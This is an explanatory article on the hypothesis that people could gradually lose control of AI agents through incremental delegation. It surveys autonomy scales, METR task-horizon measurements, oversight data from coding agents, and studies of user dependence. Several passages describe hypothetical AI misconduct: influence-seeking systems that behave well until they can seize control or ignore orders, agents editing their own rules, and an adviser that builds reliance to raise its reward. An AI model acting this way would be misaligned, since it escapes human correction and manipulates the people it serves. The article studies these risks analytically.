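# Could gradual growth in AI agents' capabilities lead to a loss of human control?

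## What would it mean to lose control of AI agents gradually?

Gradual loss of control is the hypothesis that people might lose control of artificial intelligence through many small steps, none decisive by itself, rather than in one takeover. Companies and individuals start using AI systems in inboxes, code repositories and payment systems as tools that wait for instructions. As the systems improve, users give them more access and check less of what they do. Eventually the systems shape outcomes that nobody can correct, although no one decided to give up control. Researchers dispute nearly every part of this hypothesis. Expert opinion on how likely any loss of control is "varies greatly", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

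An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. When a user asks about cheap flights to Lisbon, a chatbot writes a list, while an agent opens the airline's site, compares dates, fills in the form and, if it has the card number, pays.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two leading developers' definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes the finished task, describing "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's emphasizes who directs the work, describing language models that direct their own processes and tool use. The paper also cites a user study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent. This is a concern for oversight, which means that people check what a system does and have the power to correct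 or stop it.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

Much of the argument depends on distinguishing an agent's capability, permission and autonomy. For example, an agent might manage a small landlord's inbox. Its capability is what it can do when it tries. It can answer a tenant's complaint and could probably work out how to pay the plumber. Its permission is what the landlord allows and technically enables it to do. She has let it read and send mail but has not connected her bank account. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step. Its replies may sit in a drafts folder until she clicks "send", or go straight out.

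A better model can increase an agent's capability overnight without changing anything else. The agent's permissions change when the landlord connects the bank account, and its autonomy changes when she turns off the approval step.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision rather than an automatic result of capability. They grade it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver down to observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it does so all day in the background, unwatched. However, their definition allows the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent that asks for approval at every step may be asking a program, and only a person's approval counts toward human control.

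Six ExxonMobil researchers have built a company procedure on much the same distinction. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which sets a ceiling, and then decide how much of that to allow. Their scale runs from "hands on", where a person starts every task, to "mind off", where people write policies and the agent runs within them with no routine way of reversing what it does. At the middle level, people still supervise, and an action must be approved, reversible or safeguarded in some other way. Whether an action can be reversed depends on the job. Engineers can undo a coding agent's changes to a repository, but they cannot recall commands that an agent has already carried out in a chemical plant.

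Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at the lowest three of their five levels, and under their procedure a company can move an agent down as well as up. The procedure describes how a careful firm should behave, but it isn't evidence that firms generally do so.

### What people would be losing

Writers on loss of control seldom define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, or to "set and get goals". The goals cannot be things that are certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Achieving a goal by luck does not count either, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning.

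They name four requirements, and a heated office illustrates most of them:

- **Goal-setting.** Someone must be able to choose a temperature, and to choose a different one later.
- **A feedback loop.** The system must sense, decide and intervene, over and over: a thermometer reads the room, the thermostat compares the reading with the target, the boiler fires.
- **Enough variety of response.** Here Chin and colleagues borrow the "law of requisite variety" from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, by which a system needs a range of responses to match whatever its surroundings throw at it. A boiler too weak for a blizzard fails this test. So does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year.
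- **Aligned parts.** Where a system contains parts with goals of their own, those goals have to fit the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who aim to deliver the parcels and not to steal the truck.

Human control of AI agents is people's ability to set the agents' goals, see whether those goals are being met, and correct or withdraw the agents. Suppose a landlord's AI agent sends four hundred messages a day and she reads ten. She still sets its goals and can still switch it off, but she can no longer see whether it is meeting those goals, so she will probably not know when to intervene.

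Her trouble is far from humanity losing control of its affairs, and papers on the subject conflate the two too often. Chin and colleagues insist on asking who has control, and at what level. If one truck skids off the road, its driver has lost control, but the company sends another truck. If an earthquake stops most of the drivers, the company has lost control of its deliveries too.

Humanity is a stranger case because it has no headquarters or written goals, and nobody designed its feedback loop. It has still managed to detect and correct some problems. For example, people detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has been gradually recovering. Chin and colleagues argue that at this scale, loss of control often happens as local delegations accumulate, many of them rational for whoever makes them. The hypothesis of gradual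 loss is about banks, courts and ministries all losing the ability to follow their own work at about the same time, not just one landlord who cannot follow her own inbox.

Chin and colleagues define loss of control very broadly, and accept that missing a train or losing an election counts as some loss of control. Under their definition, people can also lose control without any machine gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. Most such losses are recoverable, so a loss has to meet a further condition to be a catastrophe, and other definitions include one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a similar test, "no clear path to regaining control". These two definitions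 are better for judging when a loss becomes serious, while Chin and colleagues' is better for identifying what people would lose.

### Sudden and gradual loss

In the older picture of AI catastrophe, people lose control suddenly. A system far more capable than people pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being shut down, so the system behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control, and then does so. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger makes it collapse.

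Preventing a sudden takeover by AI agents means guarding against a single moment, so a great deal depends on testing systems beforehand. If people lose control gradually, they have far more chances to correct course, but much less reason to use any particular one because hardly any single step seems worth opposing. Much of the dispute is about which of these two effects is stronger.

A gradual loss of control could be passive, active or a mixture of the two. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take these terms from an earlier International AI Safety Report. In a passive loss, people delegate decisions until these become too complex or opaque to oversee. In an active loss, AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of behaviours such as strategic deception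 and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. This verdict reflects the quality of the studies and is not an estimate of probability. They did not assess passive loss, so the verdict has hardly any bearing on the risk that people stop checking what AI systems do.

*What failure looks like*, an essay Paul Christiano published in March 2019, already described both routes. Christiano works on alignment, the match between what an AI system aims at and what some stated person or group wants. His concern in the essay is systems that do not aim at what their users and developers intend. He tells two stories to replace the stereotype of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise.

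In the first scenario, nothing ever visibly breaks. Machine learning is best at goals that can be measured, and it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. As organisations hand over more work to AI, the measured goals diverge from the real ones, until police forces are creating a false sense of security and hiding their failures. For a while people notice and fix the measures, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand that work over as well. A state that slows its use of AI falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Meanwhile many people really are getting richer, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

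A gradual loss of control may still end abruptly, as in Christiano's other story. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that sought influence would score well because doing a job well helps it gain influence. Such systems would look useful and harmless in their early years. The danger comes when society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack then sets off that failure. In a quieter variant, military leaders give an order one day and find that it is ignored.

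All this is conjecture, and the essay contains no experiments. Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said the point of no return would come when people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he argued, people would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AIs could together stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

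By 2025 there was a small literature on the idea. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could lose influence simply because AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system seeks power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, lists four accounts of this general kind, including Kasirzadeh's.

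### The argument in five premises

Without the scenarios, the argument comes down to this:

1. AI agents enter digital environments with few abilities and few permissions.
2. Both grow in steps, each of which looks reasonable at the time.
3. The agents' influence over outcomes grows while people's checking of them shrinks.
4. A stage comes at which correction is no longer feasible.
5. People do not act before that stage.

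The conclusion that people gradually lose control depends on all five conditions. If agents have sweeping powers from the first day, people may still lose control, but not gradually. If one of the steps looks plainly reckless, somebody has a reason to refuse it. If checking keeps pace with the agents' influence, people can oversee powerful agents as auditors oversee a bank. If correction always stays feasible, the worst outcome is serious damage that people can still correct. If people act in time, they avert a real danger.

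This argument depends on all five premises, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the chances. The premises also aren't independent. People who check less are less likely to notice trouble in time, so evidence for premise 3 is some evidence for premise 5. Someone who rejects one of the premises has answered only the argument about gradual loss of control, and still has to consider a sudden takeover.

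Premise 4 distinguishes losing control from delegating. People can delegate without losing control, as a shepherd does when a good dog herds the flock. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, does not count dependence, temporary delegation or a temporary loss of control as permanent disempowerment. People must also have permanently lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

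"Realistic" matters because people can keep formal authority after they have lost real control. A firm may keep the contractual right to switch off its billing agent long after the last employee who understood the billing has left. A change is usually called locked in when reversing it has become impossible or too costly to attempt. Before that point, firms can and do reverse changes. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna introduced an AI system that, by its own account, did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire, which was possible because there were still people available to hire.

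## How does a system that waits for instructions come to act on its own, and how fast?

A chatbot only produces text. Developers turn its language model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software called a scaffold. The model can stay the same, although companies now also train models to work inside scaffolds.

### What developers add to a chatbot

The developer first gives the model a list of tools, which are functions such as "search the inbox" or "read the calendar", and instructs it to write a request in a fixed format whenever a task needs one. The model still only produces text, but the scaffold detects requests in that format, runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text.

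After a single tool call, control returns to the person, but a loop removes that pause. The scaffold runs the model, carries out its request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again, until the model's output marks the task as finished. If a search for "plumber" finds nothing, the next pass can try "boiler repair". The loop takes a few lines of code, and it leaves the model, rather than the programmer, to determine how many steps to take and in what order.

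When the task ends, the loop ends too, and the next conversation starts blank. Developers get around this by giving the agent lasting memory, which may be just a folder of text files. The agent writes notes there and reads them the next time it runs, so an instruction from Monday can still affect what it does on Friday.

Even then, somebody has to start each task unless a timer does. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (Lahiri, 2026) describes such a timer in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that launched in late 2025. Its scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. The agent reads a checklist, looks through whatever the checklist covers (an inbox, a calendar, a code repository) and works out whether anything needs doing. If so, it acts or messages its owner. Otherwise, it returns an all-clear code, which the software hides from the owner. Owners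 can change the interval, limit the heartbeat to business hours and choose who receives the messages.

The last addition is a tool that starts another agent, with its own instructions and loop. An agent with forty invoices to check can start forty sub-agents and collect their summaries.

OpenClaw combines most of this. It connects to WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and other messaging services, keeps its memory in files, writes and runs scripts, and installs other software. It also stores its rules as plain text files in a folder it can write to. An owner can easily read and edit these rules, but as Lahiri points out, the agent can in principle edit them too. Developers don't have to allow this, since an owner could keep the files where the agent can only read them. Lahiri distinguishes three kinds of agent: those that cannot alter their heartbeat, those that can alter when they act, and those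 that can create channels and tools nobody designed.

The first premise, that agents enter digital environments with few abilities and few permissions, is about right as a history of the technology but need not hold for any particular agent today. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025 by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, still described agents as unable to reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's job. But someone who installs OpenClaw can give it access to an inbox and several messaging accounts, along with the power to run code, in a single afternoon. The project collected 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks and 240,000 by early 2026, which shows wide interest, though stars are bookmarks and don't measure use.

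### An email assistant gets promoted

The landlord could give the AI agent in her inbox new powers more slowly, adding one at a time after the last has worked well for a month or two.

| What she lets it do | What she gains | The check she gives up | The cost of undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies | Less typing | She no longer composes the reply, but still reads it | She deletes the draft |
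| Send replies | Tenants get answers at night | She no longer reads each message before it goes | She writes a correction, and may have to honour a promise |
| Schedule repairs | The plumber comes sooner | She no longer decides whether a leak needs a visit | She cancels, perhaps for a fee |
| Pay bills | No late charges | She no longer compares the invoice with the work | She asks for the money back and may not get it |
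| Delegate to sub-agents | It handles every building at once | She sees a summary of work that other agents did | She traces which agent did what, then repairs each error |

The second premise holds that abilities and permissions grow in steps that look reasonable at the time, and a sensible person might take any of the steps here. The possible harm does not grow evenly, though. The largest jump may be at the second row, where mistakes start to reach other people. A mistake with payments could lose her more money, but that risk is easier to limit because she can cap the amount at $200 and approve anything larger herself.

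The table leaves out how hard it is to undo the arrangement. In the first month, she can withdraw the assistant's access with a few clicks and go back to answering her own mail. If she has since bought three more buildings because the assistant saved her time, withdrawing its access means hiring someone. She may also have stopped reading the drafts long before she turned off the approval step.

This invented case shows only that the steps can look reasonable, not how many people take them. She could stop at the second row for good, and plenty of people might.

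### Why not leave AI as a tool?

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could stay passive. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. In his terms, a tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and reports it, while an agent carries it out. Since programmers can usually separate choosing an action from taking it, he thought they could build very capable systems that stop before acting.

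The writer Gwern Branwen answered him in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which Branwen has since expanded. The "want" in the title is a joke about incentives. The argument has an economic part and a technical part, and neither requires software to want anything.

The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a human approval takes up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else, even infinitely, makes the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program, so the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however good it gets. If the landlord's assistant writes a reply in one minute and the reply then waits 59 minutes for her click, a perfect assistant would save one minute of that hour, while removing her approval step would save 59. As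 the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, and a firm that keeps a person in the process loses ground to one that does not.

Branwen adds that the overseer may stop being useful anyway. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mainly picked among the programs' suggestions, which still improved play considerably. By about 2007, in Branwen's account, human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

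I'd expect the economic half to hold wherever speed matters most, though it is an argument against approving everything, not against approving anything.

A landlord who approves only payments above $200 keeps most of the speed and still checks the payments that matter most. Branwen also concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents.

The technical half of Branwen's argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem, while a tool uses what it is given. Branwen also argues that an agent can match any tool by declining to act, so in principle it never does worse. The evidence here is more mixed. Language models acquired most of their general ability passively, by predicting text that people had written. Their more recent gains in coding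 and mathematics owe much to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed.

Branwen predicts what people will build. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue about what they ought to build. They grade systems by how much of a program's course the model determines:

1. The program prints the model's output, and nothing else depends on it.
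2. The output selects between paths that a programmer wrote.
3. The output selects a function and the inputs to it.
4. The model also determines which step comes next and whether to continue. People still decide which functions exist.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Only the fifth level counts as fully autonomous, and they want developers to stay below it because errors compound. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong just gives a wrong answer, but at the third level the same mistake can lead to the wrong tool, and at the fourth to a chain of actions based on it. A system free to write and run any code could also override people's controls on it. They accept that autonomy has benefits, such as helping a blind person navigate a busy station staircase, but think semi-autonomous systems can provide much of the benefit at less risk.

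Their evidence is a review of products, research and marketing, sorted by the values at stake. It gives good reasons to expect more risk with more autonomy, but it does not measure how much the risk grows. The scale also describes a program's structure better than the harm it could do. A coding agent in a sealed test environment could be at level five and the landlord's bill-paying assistant at level four, yet only the assistant can empty her account. OpenClaw's users routinely cross the line drawn in 2025, whenever the agent writes and runs a script without firm limits.

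### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock, has each agent attempt them, and fits a curve:

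*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person is someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, rather than an employee who knows it well.

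The horizon has grown from minutes to hours. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated it at about three and a half minutes for an early version of GPT-4, just over three and a half hours for GPT-5, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 followed soon afterwards at roughly 12 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

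*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) introduced much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

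Even people who follow this closely have guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours, about a working week, as her 80th percentile. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Some doublings are also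 harder than others. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's main suite consists mostly of software tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, which is why the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, according to *Have AI capabilities accelerated* by the research group Epoch AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.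 Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the projections for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models in September 2026, he projects 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, implying an estimate of about 12 minutes. His benchmark horizons are reconstructed from another index, not measured by METR, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. These problems are unlikely to explain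 the whole gap. The gap suggests that agents will be ready for messy jobs later than the benchmark horizons imply, which gives people more time to decide what to hand over. Writing and testing software is an exception because the benchmark tasks are close to the job.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The pace could change if AI helps build better AI. In 2026 METR spent about 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, where it had access to internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

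METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

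Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, while the internal models make a steady acceleration much clearer.

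Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the rate of progress implies a far larger effect on the researchers. She did not work on the assessment and has not seen the redacted parts. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on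 that simple model.

Small steps can still come quickly, which matters for the second premise. A company that reviews its agents' permissions once a year would be reviewing very different agents each time. Developers can also cross a warning threshold without being sure they have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

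### How steady progress can produce a sudden change

A small chance of error at each step matters more in a longer task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing all *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
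| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Suppose a firm has a 100-step job and will tolerate one failure in ten. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step fails the job nearly two times in three, so the firm has no use for it unsupervised. At 99.9%, it succeeds about nine times in ten. Even if the error rate per step falls gradually from 1% to 0.1% over a series of releases, the firm might remove the approval step all at once, because an agent that was useless last year is good enough now.

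The same arithmetic helps explain why horizons can grow so fast. The number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that number. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in about a year.

Real agents don't fit the calculation exactly. It assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors are independent, but METR found that GPT-5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent may therefore improve by mastering new kinds of task as well as by making fewer errors. Agents can also notice and fix mistakes that can be undone, which makes long jobs easier than the table suggests.

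Firms also differ in how much failure they will tolerate. A marketing agency might accept one failure in ten, while a hospital would not accept one in ten thousand, and these differences would stagger adoption over years. But thousands of firms may rent the same model, and an upgrade can reach all of them on the same day.

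## Do people check AI less as it becomes more useful?

The third premise is that agents gain influence over outcomes while people check them less. There is decent evidence that people require approval for fewer of an agent's actions as they get used to it. It is much less clear whether they are being careless, because it can be sensible to check a reliable system less often.

### A system that can only give advice

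The most passive kind of AI can only give advice, which has no effect unless a person chooses to act on it. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is one such system. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models mathematically how such a system could still gain influence. For example, someone might find that an assistant's directions are usually right and stop checking them. A year later, they might follow the route turn by turn and be unable to work it out alone.

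The central variable in the model, ε, is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the system recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message then changes ε:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

δ is how fast reliance fades, η is how strongly a message increases it, and 1 − ε is how much further it can grow. η is high for flattering or engaging messages and zero for a plain answer. If every message has an η of 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 63% of the time after 100 messages.

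The system's reward is the user's approval. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on the system second-guess it less, so they rate the same answer more highly. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and loses some approval now, but it raises approval in every later round, so the system earns more reward overall. Reliance also gives each later message more influence on what the person does.

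Under the same reward, the best policy for the system can be to answer plainly or to build reliance first, depending on how long the conversation lasts. In Oberman's smallest example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 at once and adds 0.01 to each later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a conversation of 15 rounds, sending one at the start gains about 0.097 in later rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, so the best policy is simply to answer. In 16 rounds it gains about 0.102, so building reliance increases the total reward. If the conversation never ends, the best policy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time, and to answer plainly after that.

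This is a problem for safety checks at launch. Testers might correctly certify on the first day that users hardly follow the advice. They might also require that no single message change a person's behaviour by more than the system's current influence allows. Oberman proves that every message automatically passes this second test, because a message can only work through the share of behaviour that already follows advice. But that share grows, and a system that gives enough weight to the future can push a person's loss past any limit short of total loss without ever failing the test. By loss, Oberman means what the person could no longer secure if the advice turned bad. Someone with a kind adviser may be doing very well and still be unable to resist if the adviser stopped being kind.

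Two safeguards work better. A fixed cap on the system's influence limits how much people can lose from then on, although the system may still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap. Wiping the system's memory often enough removes that reason, because the system never has time to benefit from the reliance it builds. Neither safeguard undoes the results of advice people have already followed, and both make the system less useful. Developers have instead been giving agents lasting memory.

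The model shows that growing dependence is possible but doesn't measure how common it is, and nobody has measured its constants. Its biggest omission is probably whether the advice turned out well, since reliance in the model depends only on the kind of message the system sends. Real drivers, for example, stop trusting a program that sends them down a flooded road. The people in the model also cannot use the advice to form a better plan of their own. On the other hand, the model leaves out the loss of unassisted skill, which would make the problem worse. Its result about launch checks applies only if testers never repeat them. Testers who measured reliance every month would see it rising.

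### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Real chats offer some support for Oberman's assumption that people give higher ratings to a system they defer to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the consumer chatbot Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models read and grade the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the grades fell within one severity level of a human's.

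They looked for three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, the chatbot confirms a false or doubtful belief, such as a user's conviction that the secret services are stalking them. In value-judgment distortion, users hand over moral judgments, asking whether a partner is a bad person or whether they themselves were wrong. In action distortion, they hand over decisions that depend on their own values. For example, some users asked for a message to a romantic interest, sent it word for word, and came back to ask what to say next.

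Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 76,000 cases daily. The other two types each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

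Users usually invited the distortion by asking for verdicts and scripts, and they seldom pushed back on the answers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words and showed signs of regret, but not when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false.

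A company that trained directly on such ratings might therefore reward dependence, much as in Oberman's model. However, companies generally train on more than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite distortion. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of distorting answers changed little.

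In the rated sample, the share of conversations with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. The study has no stronger evidence of a trend, and the causes of the rise are uncertain. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the rise took several months. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of it, since the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in the chatbot. Better models may also have given people fewer basic failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those they rated.

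The study measures potential for harm, and it is rarely clear from a transcript whether harm followed. For example, a person who copies out a breakup message may agree with every word. Signs that users had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report regret. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether any one person relied on Claude more in December than in June. Testing the third premise would require that comparison.

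### Approving less, interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks users to approve each action. People who have used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more. New users stop it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners approve each step in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, overseeing an agent well means being able to intervene when it matters.

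That is a reasonable interpretation, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of careful watching than they seem. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that the rise is slight, and even experienced users don't interrupt about nine turns in ten. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention, but not that they caught a mistake. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, and some might have preferred to intervene less from the start.

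Other figures in the study suggest that people give agents more freedom partly out of habit and partly because the agents have improved. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew steadily, without a jump at each new model, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, which would be a reasonable response to Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubling over the same period.

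Less reassuringly, among businesses using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, but long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. Most of this work had low stakes. Claude classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, so these habits may not predict how closely bank clerks or nurses would check AI.

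The third premise is therefore partly right about coding agents. People require advance approval less often as they gain experience, but they replace some of it with another kind of checking, whose quality nobody has measured.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Watching an agent only helps if people notice its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and some of the clearest measurements now come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence.

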